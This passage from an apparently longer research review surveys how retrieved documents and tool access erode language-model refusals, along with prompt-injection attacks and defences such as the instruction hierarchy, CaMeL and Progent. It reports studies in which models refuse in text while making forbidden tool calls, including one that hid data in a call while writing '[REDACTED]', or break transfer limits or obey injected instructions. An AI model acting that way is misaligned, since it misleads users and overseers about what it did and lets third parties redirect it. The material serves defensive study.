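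The mean harm scores were 2.47 inline, 2.66 tool-fetched and 2.44 decoupled, compared with 1.80 for no page. Most of the increase occurred even without a tool. The comparison between inline and tool-fetched pages is imperfect because the inline condition lacked the tool-use instructions, which included an instruction for the model to answer the request using what it fetched. The tool-fetched and decoupled conditions shared these instructions, so the 0.22-point difference between them is better evidence that timing matters.

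The researchers call this difference a *commitment bias*. They think a model that has already fetched a page for a harmful request is less likely to refuse afterwards. They also considered whether the extra message simply gave the model another chance to refuse. In a separate test on six models, adding a harmless greeting before the tool-fetched request lowered the score by 0.10, about a third of the 0.29 drop from decoupling, so an extra message explains only part of the effect.

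Decoupling didn't make the models less useful, as their average accuracy on harmless trivia questions rose from 69% to 85%. But it doesn't always improve safety. DeepSeek-V3 was 0.37 points more compliant in the decoupled condition.

### Agents that search

All these experiments gave the model a document or told it where to find one. An agent that decides whether to search may refuse before it retrieves anything. When Nawal and colleagues made fetching optional, models tried to fetch a page for between 1.4% (o4-mini) and 85.1% (Qwen2.5-3B) of harmful requests.

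Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, measured refusal in agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. They also tested versions of the open models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. These are the refusal rates, in percent, on harmful tasks from a benchmark called SafeArena:

| Model | No search | Wikipedia | Web | Refusal direction removed, no search |
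|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90 | 62 | 67 | 10 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82 | 65 | 62 | 58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 88 | 63 | 61 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B | 86 | 57 | 57 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 68 | 57 | not tested |

Refusal fell in every model, though GPT-4o-mini's drop with Wikipedia is within the margin of error. Yu and colleagues write that search often makes aligned models less safe than altered versions with refusal removed. For refusal, this claim fits their questions about stereotypes better than their harmful requests, which the agents in the main comparison always refused more often than the altered models did. In one later test that does support the claim, Llama-3.2-3B used a retriever that matches documents by meaning and refused only 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 54% for the altered version without retrieval.

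Larger models kept more of their refusals. With Wikipedia, the refusal rate on SafeArena fell from 82% to 24% in the smallest Gemma model (1 billion parameters) and from 91% to 70% in the largest (27 billion). Instructions to consider safety before searching and answering also helped, but usually didn't restore the original rate.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of the retrieved content, because in their experiments a single document caused most of the change, and more documents or a more accurate search made little further difference. But they measured search accuracy on a fact-checking dataset, not on the harmful requests, and they never deliberately supplied irrelevant documents. Every version of the agent may have found relevant pages for the harmful requests, so these experiments can't establish that content doesn't matter. The agent software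 also added instructions to search and answer, which might weaken refusal by themselves.

### Where the results conflict

In the controlled experiments, irrelevant documents did little harm, but the results differed for relevant documents that didn't contain the answer. In the experiment by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, such documents clearly increased harmful answers in only one of five models. An and colleagues found increases in most of their models, as did Nawal and colleagues.

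Part of the explanation is probably the choice of models. The exception in the first experiment was Qwen-2.5-7B, and half of the models that Nawal and colleagues averaged belong to the same family. Their pages that discussed a subject without providing what was asked raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm score by 1.65 points, but raised those of Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B by only about 0.4. The scale may account for some of this remaining rise, since a response can move from 1 to 2 by offering general information, which a classifier that only separates safe from unsafe answers may still call safe. (The Llama figures are also less reliable, because nearly half of that model's final outputs were further tool calls instead of answers.)

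The requests also differed between studies. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for specific facts from particular articles, which a small model often lacks. Requests in the other studies were often for things like misleading speeches or threats, which a model can write without such facts. If relevant documents mainly release information a model already has, they should do more harm when that information is enough to comply. Nawal and colleagues found this in Qwen-2.5-14B. With an opposing page, its mean harm score was 4.15 on requests it could fulfil once its refusals were disabled, and 2.25 on the others.

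The instruction to use only the documents may also have kept harm low in the first experiment, by giving the models another reason to decline. It can't be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues used a similar instruction and still found large increases. None of the four studies tested what happens when the model receives the retrieval instruction but no documents, so we don't know how much the instruction changes refusal on its own. The studies also didn't include any current frontier models.

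## Adding tools

A tool that fetches a web page only adds text to the model's context. Other tools can transfer money or change a student's grade, so a model that uses them can do harm without writing a harmful sentence.

Developers describe each tool in the context with a name, a sentence or two about what it does, and a list of parameters. A tool that retrieves patient records might have one parameter for the patient's number and another for whether to include protected health information. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and the parameter values in a fixed format, and a program outside the model recognises the format and runs the function. The model produces calls the same way it produces sentences, one token at a time.

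Refusal training mostly makes sentences such as "I can't help with that" probable after a harmful request. In a chat, such a sentence usually takes the place of the harmful answer. With tools, one response can contain both the sentence and a call. Let T mean that the text declines and C that the response includes a forbidden call. Then

P(C) = P(C and T) + P(C and not T).

A model that declines 90% of the time could make forbidden calls at any rate from 0 to 100% if it can decline and make the call together. If the two never occurred together, it would make forbidden calls at most 10% of the time.

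### Listing a tool and asking for a call

The drop in Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from 94% to 10% combined several changes, which Rodríguez and colleagues also tested in stages. They first used a system prompt that described the model as an autonomous assistant with tools, but listed none. They then listed the tools, including one that could carry out the harmful request, but asked for an answer in prose. Finally, they asked the model to act by calling a tool. These are the refusal rates for five of their eight models, in percent:

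| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools listed, prose requested | Tools listed, call requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |

The agent prompt alone made little consistent difference. Listing the tools lowered refusal in all eight models and accounted for 23% to 62% of the total drop, even though the instructions called for prose. The scoring method also changes at this step, as described earlier. This change could understate the drop as easily as overstate it, because the tool check detects only the harmful call and would miss a harmful answer in prose.

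### Declining in words while making the call

Cartagena and Teixeira built a benchmark, GAP, to count responses in which T and C occur together. In February 2026 they ran it on six recent models in six regulated settings: drug trials, finance, schools, personnel, law and computer infrastructure. The tools were mock-ups that returned invented data. A fixed program checked every call against a definition of the forbidden actions, so the main results don't depend on a judge model. Of the 17,420 runs, 3,887 used legitimate requests, and the program wrongly flagged 3.8% of these (14.2% for DeepSeek V3.2). Most of the other requests were worded to get past refusals, so the rates for those requests are not typical of ordinary use.

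Each request came with one of three system prompts. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and one encouraged it to call tools freely. The first three columns show the percentage of runs without a forbidden call, and the last two the percentage without any call:

| Model | Neutral | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging | No call, neutral | No call, safety prompt |
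|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 74 | 93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 22 | 67 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 21 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 7 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 19 | 58 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 14 | 53 |

Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the safe rate by 21 points in Claude and by 57 in GPT-5.2. DeepSeek was safest when the prompt encouraged tool use because, for unexplained reasons, it then made fewer calls.

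Cartagena and Teixeira found that even with the safety prompt, models refused in writing but also made a forbidden tool call in 219 runs, about 5% of the runs with that prompt. All six models did this at least once. With the tool-encouraging prompt, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

Some of these cases may be less contradictory than they seem. The scoring uses the final message, which the model writes after the tools have returned their results, so a model may have looked up a record and then declined to reveal it. Cartagena and Teixeira count this as a violation because a real system would already have run the query. That is right if the rule restricts access to the record, but less clearly right if it restricts only disclosure. It is harder to excuse the cases in which GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its text while putting the actual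 personal data into the call.

The safety prompt worked mainly by stopping tool calls altogether. In GPT-5.2, the share of runs without any call rose by 45 percentage points, more than the 42-point improvement in safety. When GPT-5.2 did use tools, it avoided forbidden calls in only 15% of runs, up from 11% with the neutral prompt.

Cartagena and Teixeira find similar figures for the other models. With the neutral prompt, and counting only runs with at least one call, all six models were safe 11% to 24% of the time. They think this suggests that Claude's advantage comes mostly from a tendency to avoid tools, and that its safety reasoning is no better. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request. A model that declined 95 of 100 harmful requests without making a call, and made a forbidden call on the other five, would score 0% on this measure.

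To tell whether a model avoids tools selectively, we also need to know how often it uses them for harmless requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* makes this comparison with a tool that fetches a web page. Each model received the same address with either a harmful request or a request to summarise the page. Seven open models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests and 95% to 100% of the harmless ones. The ranges for three commercial models were 21% to 44% and 93% to 99%, respectively. Whether the models call a tool therefore depends on what the user wants.

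The requests in the same experiment were plain, with no special wording, and the open models still wrote a refusal alongside 33.6% of the calls they made for harmful requests. Fetching a page is less serious than changing a grade, since a model could fetch it and then give a safe answer. Not making a call isn't always safe, though. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 8% of the harmful requests, but it gave a harmful answer to another 60% without fetching the page.

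### One decision or two?

To explain the mismatch, Cartagena and Teixeira propose a *dual pathway hypothesis* that models write text and choose tool calls through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affects the first. As evidence, they cite runs in which a program blocked forbidden calls, but the models attempted them about as often as when nothing was blocked. (The test could only detect changes of roughly 10 points or more.) The evidence is weak because blocking a call is not safety training. Their text-only safety prompt changed the tool calls of every model.

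*Before Retrieval Begins* trained seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and no tool calls. In three of them, page fetching for harmful requests fell by 20, 55 and 62 points, while the models continued to fetch pages for harmless requests. The refusals could not have carried over to tool calls if writing text and calling tools were fully separate. The results for the other four models are inconclusive because the training also damaged their use of tools for harmless requests. Each model's results come from a single training run.

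### The same request with and without tools

Gupta and colleagues measure how often a refusal in chat fails to carry over to the corresponding tool call. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, arranged in triples. Each triple expresses one intent as a chat request, an ordinary request with tools, and a request with tools and added pressure. Half of the triples are harmful, which gives 384 harmful triples per model. As in GAP, a program checks the tool calls, using 20 definitions of forbidden actions.

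Let R be the set of harmful triples whose chat version the model refused. For a tool version m, ordinary or pressured, the *conditioned divergence* is the share of R in which that version led to an unsafe call:

**Dₘ = |{t ∈ R : unsafeₘ(t)}| / |R|.**

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 chat requests. It made unsafe calls on the ordinary tool versions of 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence is 51.9%. The table shows the results for ordinary tool requests, in percent. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

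| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, refused in chat (Dₘ) | Unsafe call, not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 35.4 | 28.7 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0 | 28.9 | 22.9 | 48 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3 | 17.2 | 13.2 | 24 |
| Command-R-7B | 66.7 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 14 |

Models were less likely to make an unsafe tool call if they had refused the request in chat, but the rate fell by close to half only in Llama and Gemma. For Qwen, refusal in chat is a very weak predictor of what the model will do with tools.

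Gupta and colleagues chose this measure so that a model's general refusal rate wouldn't affect it, but the measure still compares models on different requests. Mistral refused fewer than half of the chat requests, probably the most blatant ones, while Llama's refusals must include milder cases. Command-R's low figure is also partly due to how rarely it used tools. It made a call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. For harmless requests, it made a call 40% of the time, compared with 83% for Llama.

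The failure occurred even without pressure in the wording. Pressure raised the divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen and from 29% to 35% in Mistral, but not in the other three models.

Compared with a neutral prompt, a system prompt with explicit safety rules reduced the divergence in every model, but by very different amounts. The divergence fell from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen and from 25% to 23% in Mistral. A prompt that encouraged tool use raised it from 25% to 49% in Mistral and from 8% to 18% in Command-R, but did not raise it in the other models.

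In this comparison, the tool versions name a tool and the chat versions don't, so the difference might come partly from the wording. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the wording fixed in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two models a rule that no bank transfer may exceed $1,000 and that nobody may split a larger sum to get around the limit. The users made ordinary business requests. Without tools, Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rule. With a transfer tool, it broke the rule or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of requests that called the transfer an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B always followed the rule for plain requests but broke it or tried to in 76% of the adjustment requests.

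This is good evidence that the wording isn't the whole cause. But the chat result is a weak baseline, because a model without a transfer tool can break such a rule only by giving bad advice. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For one type of request, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs when a program blocked them, but completed them in only 41% of runs when nothing blocked them, even though it supposedly received the same information in both settings and its output wasn't random.

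### Restoring the refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues then looked for the cause in the models' activations. They computed a refusal direction r from the chat requests at one layer of each model and measured how far each prompt's activation lay along r just before the model began its response.

In four of the five models, this signal was weaker on average when the request came with tools. The fifth, Llama, showed no significant change. Within the tool runs, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five models, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with an unsafe call has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen run without one.

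A weak signal could predict unsafe calls without causing them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues used *activation patching*. Let h be the activation in a tool run, p its position along r, and p₀ the position for the matching chat request. They replace h with

h′ = h + (p₀ − p) r.

If the signal was 5 in chat and 2 with tools, the patch adds 3 along r and leaves everything else at that point unchanged. They then checked which unsafe calls disappeared. All figures are percentages:

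| Model | Unsafe before patching | Unsafe calls that reverted | Reverted to a safe call | Reverted to no call | Unsafe share of remaining calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 89 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 20 | 6 | 13 | 93 |
| Command-R-7B | 12 | 34 | 6 | 29 | 92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 13 | 90 | 3 | 87 | 80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 61 | 13 | 3 | 9 | 96 |

In four models, restoring the weaker signal prevented some of the unsafe calls, but fewer than it should have if the weaker signal were the only cause. It therefore seems to be one of several causes. The rest of the refusal computation may use other directions, layers or token positions, which the patch didn't change.

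Gemma appears to be the exception, but its 90% comes from only about 40 unsafe calls, and the patch mostly stopped it from calling tools. Patching also reverted 13% of Llama's unsafe calls, even though Llama's signal had not fallen on average. The signal may have fallen for those particular requests, or almost any disturbance may stop some calls, in which case the other models' figures are somewhat too high. Llama's unsafe rate before patching was 61%, about twice its rate in the main test.

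The chosen directions are questionable measures of refusal. Removing such a direction should make a model refuse less, as it did in Command-R, Mistral and, weakly, Llama. But refusal of harmful chat requests rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen and from 66% to 100% in Gemma. Only Command-R's direction passed a standard check that removing it barely disturbs the model's answers to harmless requests.

Adding more of the signal to every response, known as *steering*, wasn't a practical safeguard. In Mistral, a small amount lowered unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful requests without reducing tool use for harmless ones. About twice that amount nearly eliminated unsafe calls, but calls for harmless requests fell from 51% to 5%. In Llama, nearly eliminating unsafe calls also cut calls for harmless requests from 93% to 12%. The signal seems to influence whether the model uses a tool at all more than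 which calls it makes.

### The same reading, a different response

Rodríguez and colleagues' measurements help explain why restoring the signal has so little effect. The harm direction they computed from chat, by contrasting harmful with harmless requests, still separated harmful from harmless tool requests with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.91.

They then compared requests with the same reading along a common harm direction, and the models still refused less often with tools. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat. The difference was smaller among the requests with the highest readings. This suggests that, with tools, a request needs a higher harm reading before the models refuse it. If so, restoring the reading to its chat level, as Gupta and colleagues did, will prevent only some unsafe calls.

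Rodríguez and colleagues found that adding tools moved activations no further along the harm direction than along randomly chosen directions. This is in some tension with the findings of Gupta and colleagues, because the weaker signal they measured might be part of a general change in the activations, similar to modality drift with pictures, rather than a specific weakening of refusal.

In the seven models that Rodríguez and colleagues could analyse this way, the harm reading also depended on partly different units in chat and with tools. In each setting, disabling the units that mattered most there reduced the reading more than disabling those that mattered most in the other. This fits the dual pathway hypothesis better than the behavioural results do, but the difference could still come from pretraining, refusal training or training in tool use.

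### Stronger models and longer tasks

Gupta and colleagues recorded single tool calls without running them, so their results can't show whether a model would stop after seeing a tool's output or go on to do more damage. They also tested open-weight models of modest strength. Cartagena and Teixeira tested stronger models and let them continue for up to ten turns, but most of their requests were adversarial.

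Newer models show the effect too, sometimes in a milder form. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) compares models that accept images, with and without tools, on three sets of harmful requests. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools on every set, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For proprietary models, the rate rose from 22.1% to 26.3%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest rate without tools, went from 13.6% to 18.1%. The requests and scoring differ from those in the other experiments, so the smaller effect doesn't prove that newer models are more consistent.

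*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares language models on their own with the same models inside agent programs for scientific work, which add tools and instructions. One program, STELLA, raised accuracy on a test of difficult science questions by 14 points and left the rate of harmful answers unchanged. The results varied more when an automated procedure reworded the requests to get past refusals. Inside another program, CACTUS, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 80% to 8%, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 2% to 60%. With GPT-5.2, the same program raised refusals from 10% to 40% and lowered harmful answers from 56% to 36%. Each figure comes from one run of 50 requests, but the changes are large and in opposite directions, so a developer can't infer how a set of tools will affect one model from how it affects another.

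## When documents and tool results are read as instructions

Retrieved documents and tool results often contain requests or instructions, such as a request in an email or the steps in a manual. A model that reads this material for a user has to work out which requests and instructions to follow.

Training on requests and answers rewards a model for carrying out the requests in its context. While only the developer and the user write that context, a model that carries out every request in it behaves the same as one that carries out only the developer's and the user's requests, so no test in this setting can show which rule a model has learned. The two rules lead to different behaviour once the context includes other people's writing. Suppose a user wants a summary of her email, and the sender of one message asks for confirmation of receipt. A model that carries out every request sends the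 confirmation, while one that follows only the developer and the user just mentions the request in its summary.

*Indirect prompt injection* means putting instructions in third-party content, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, so that a model working for someone else will follow them. Developers defend against it either by training the model to rank sources by authority or by building the surrounding program so that third-party text can't determine the model's actions.

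### What the text doesn't reveal

The right response to a request depends on its wording and on the authority of whoever wrote it. In the restricted setting every writer had authority, so the model could learn to respond correctly from the wording alone.

In chat formats, the program that assembles the context puts a marker before each message to show whether it came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool. But the network may not rely on these markers. In ordinary training conversations, text marked as the user's is also written like a user's, so the network could identify the speaker from style alone. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) separates the two cues by placing identical passages of web text inside each of five role markers. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to recognise the marker from the network's activations. On other text, the classifier's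 output also changed with style, position and plain statements about who was speaking. The network had learned to use these cues as a shortcut, like the background in the bird photographs.

Even a model that used the markers perfectly could not tell from them whether an email in a tool result came from the user's manager or a stranger, because the marker is the same in both cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is genuine, but it can't establish that from the email alone.

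### Ranking the sources

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed the first fix in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which was for models to give the developer's messages priority over the user's, and the user's over tool results. They call a lower-ranked instruction *aligned* if it serves the higher-ranked ones and *misaligned* if it opposes them or has nothing to do with them. Under their proposal, a model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, or refuse if it can't proceed without following a misaligned one.

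"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of examples. For aligned instructions, a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" was split into parts, which were placed in messages of different rank, and the target was the answer to the whole request. For misaligned instructions, the target was the answer the model would have given if it had never seen them. For browsing examples, another model inserted instructions into search results, and the target was still the original answer. This training therefore teaches the model to treat inserted instructions as irrelevant content. The model also became more resistant to kinds of attack absent from the training data, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

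In 2025 other researchers tried to make the distinction between instructions and data more prominent. *ASIDE* gives a word a different input vector depending on whether it appears in an instruction or in data. SecAlign, which Meta released as a version of its Llama model, is trained to give tool results less weight.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the hierarchy as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that satisfies the instructions of the i-th source, in descending order of rank. Then

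Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set isn't empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Suppose the developer requires Spanish, the user wants at most 100 words, and a web page contains an instruction to respond in English. The model can follow the first two instructions by responding in Spanish in at most 100 words. Responding in English would break the developer's requirement, so the model ignores the page's instruction.

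If the page instead asked for an extra link in the reply, the request would conflict with neither instruction, and the formula would allow it unless the developer had already forbidden such additions. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by treating every instruction found during browsing or tool use as misaligned. That blocks the link, but also installation steps that the user wants the model to follow.

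Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks so simple that a failure would almost always come from misapplying the instruction hierarchy. In each task, a high-ranked message sets a constraint, such as a word the model must not use, and a short program checks the response. A second model writes a conflicting lower-ranked message, tests it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revises it several times. GPT-5-Mini then earns reward for keeping to the original constraint.

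After the training, the model resisted 100% of attacks on OpenAI's internal injection test, up from 44%. On CyberSecEval 2, a public test, the share rose only from 88% to 91%. The model's win rate in chat against an older model fell from 71% to 66%. The researchers also paid people to keep revising attacks on the training tasks. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, or 7.1% when a second model checked the responses. The tasks tested artificial constraints, so these figures don't show how often attacks on agents would succeed.

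A model can also do well in such training by refusing whenever a request looks suspicious. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues therefore included harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. When they left these out, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

Training a model on more attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on the output of two attack programs. After the model was trained on 7,132 successful attacks from one program, new attacks hijacked it on up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with up to 11 after training on 4,282 attacks from the other. The numbers are small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four comparisons.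 The researchers think both programs mostly reworded a few techniques, so a larger collection added little variety.

### Fixing the plan before reading

The second repair doesn't depend on the model recognising an injection. Its best-known form is CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

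Suppose a user asks the system to send Tuesday's meeting notes to the address in Anna's latest email. A *privileged* model receives only this request and writes the plan: find the email, extract the address, find the notes, and send them. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The program carries out the plan and records where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks the values against a policy. The policy might require the user's confirmation before the program sends private notes to an address that came from an email.

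*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that in a design with a fixed plan and two models, text in the email can't add a tool call. It can only make the quarantined model's answer wrong, for example by changing the address. That risk is why CaMeL also checks the values. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly notes that if the quarantined model drafts a reply to an email, the email may influence the draft's text even though it can't influence what the system does with the draft.

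Tracking where each value came from isn't always enough. Suppose the plan sends one of two standard messages, depending on what the private notes contain. Neither message includes anything from the notes, but the recipient can infer something about them from which message arrives. The program therefore also has to track what influenced the choice of branch.

Other designs fix permissions instead of the whole plan. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), Progent derives the minimum permissions needed for the user's request and applies them to every later call. The FIDES policy forbids consequential calls whenever the context contains untrusted content, according to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026).

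### The cost in usefulness

Many of these researchers use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks. The table gives the percentage of its tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking. The rows use different models, so figures can be compared only within a row. The figures for CaMeL and Progent come from *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), those for SecAlign from *Heads of Security* (2026), and those for PIPETTE, a training method that rewards variety in the attacks, from Help Net Security.

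| Defence | Type | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Fixed plan | 84 | 77 |
| Progent | Fixed permissions | 79.4 | 76.3 |
| SecAlign | Training | 53.7 | 67.0 |
| PIPETTE | Training | 61.9 | 65.0 |

Progent lowered the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Under attack, agents with Progent completed 61.3% of their users' tasks, compared with 54.0% for agents without it, so a small drop in task completion when there is no attack may be worth accepting.

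The loss in performance can be much larger. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with the small model GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 30% of the tasks and used more than twice as many tokens as Progent. A weak model may struggle to write a complete plan in advance, which would explain part of the loss.

Some tasks don't suit a fixed plan, however good the planner is. If a user says "do what my manager asks in her email", the right actions depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes branches and loops for what the screen might show, but these cover only what it anticipated. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which uses a formally verified program to track information, still had to relax the protection for some kinds of task. In multi-agent systems, changing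 how the agents are connected recovers some of the lost usefulness, but *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds a limit to this too.

### Failure rates in developers' tests

OpenAI's own figures show that its models' resistance to prompt injection depends on the channel. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks in chat but 3.77% of those in content that an agent processed. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI figures for the newer GPT-6 Sol that amount to failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. The attacks weren't necessarily matched across channels, so some of the difference may come from the attacks themselves.

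VentureBeat reports an even larger contrast for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 injection attempts failed. When the model controlled a screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

Rates for single attempts are hard to convert into rates for a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability

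1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports results from a test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which prompt injection against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. If attempts were independent, the 15-attempt rate would be about 38%. Successes therefore seem to be concentrated in particular scenarios, with the others safer than the average.

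Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, did much better on the same test, with attacks succeeding 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 scenarios in Anthropic's browser tests. If these scenarios were a random sample of the situations the model will encounter, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Attackers don't choose situations at random, so the rate could be higher than that.

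### Can training be enough?

The best evidence that training helps is how quickly these rates have fallen. On the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on injections from a model built to find them, and GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to that model's attacks. PIPETTE kept the success rate of ordinary attacks on AgentDojo below 0.5% without making the agents less useful. That result doesn't fit the claim in *Kairos* (2026) that defences of this kind either leave the attack rate on AgentDojo nearly unchanged or disable the agent.

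However, some of the success comes from safeguards outside the model. In browser tests of Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the model alone and 0.5% with safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. PIPETTE's rate rose when attackers could revise their injections about 250 times, reaching as much as 10% on a set of difficult tasks. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that training has made attacks much harder. He still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because even 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out a better attack succeeding.

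Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think that training of this kind also aims at the wrong target. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differ in one clause, where one version claims that the assistant is already authorised to act and the other makes an ordinary request. In half the tests, the user had asked only for reading or summarising, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Llama-3.3-70B still sent an email in 54.0% of these cases with the claim and 49.8% without it. SecAlign, which starts from the same model, did so in 88.2% and 85.1%. In a separate set of injections that neither model obeyed, SecAlign reported 54.6% to the user, while Llama reported 89.8%.

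This is strong evidence that a model can resist known injections without understanding what the user has authorised. It is weaker evidence against training in general, since SecAlign is one method on one model. The system prompt also allowed actions that matched verifiable company policy, so some of the emails the researchers counted as errors may be defensible.

They also argue informally that no fixed policy can work perfectly. For any action that is sometimes legitimate, an attacker can supply a false context that would justify it. The attack succeeds if the system accepts that context, but rejecting the context also blocks honest requests that depend on it. The argument applies to CaMeL as much as to training, because a system that never lets an email affect its choice of action will also ignore a genuine approval sent by email.

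The argument assumes that the system can't check the claim. If the agent can look up the refund in an approval register that the sender can't edit, it can treat the two cases differently. Many everyday claims have no such register, but the actions that would do the most damage, such as payments, often have one.

Several developers already combine the approaches. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes checks in the model that encourage it to treat websites and emails as information, and fixed rules outside the model that restrict which addresses it can contact. Google says it uses the fixed rules because no detector catches every injection. These rules protect against leaks through web addresses even when the model has been deceived, but they can't correct a false statement that the model copies into a summary.

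## What further training breaks and repairs

The training that made GPT-5-Mini resist injected instructions also lowered its win rate in ordinary chat. Training a model to use a new channel can have similar side effects, because many of the same weights process both the new and old inputs. A rule can therefore fail afterwards even when the new channel is empty.

### How new training overwrites an old rule

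Suppose a model's output is θ + φz, where z is 1 for requests with an image and 0 for those without. The right output is 3 with an image and 1 without. The model starts with θ = 1 and φ = 0, which is right for text, and developers then train it only on requests with images. As with the constant input in the earlier classifier, training changes both weights equally, so each rises by 1. With θ = 2 and φ = 1, the model gives the right output for every request with an image, but its output without an image has risen from 1 to 2.

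The developers could have prevented this by keeping θ fixed or by mixing text-only examples into the training. Either way, training would have ended at θ = 1 and φ = 2, which is right in both cases.

For a larger model, let L_old be the loss on examples of the old rule and L_new the loss on the new examples. A small training step of size η on the new examples changes the old loss by approximately

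ΔL_old ≈ −η ∇L_old · ∇L_new.

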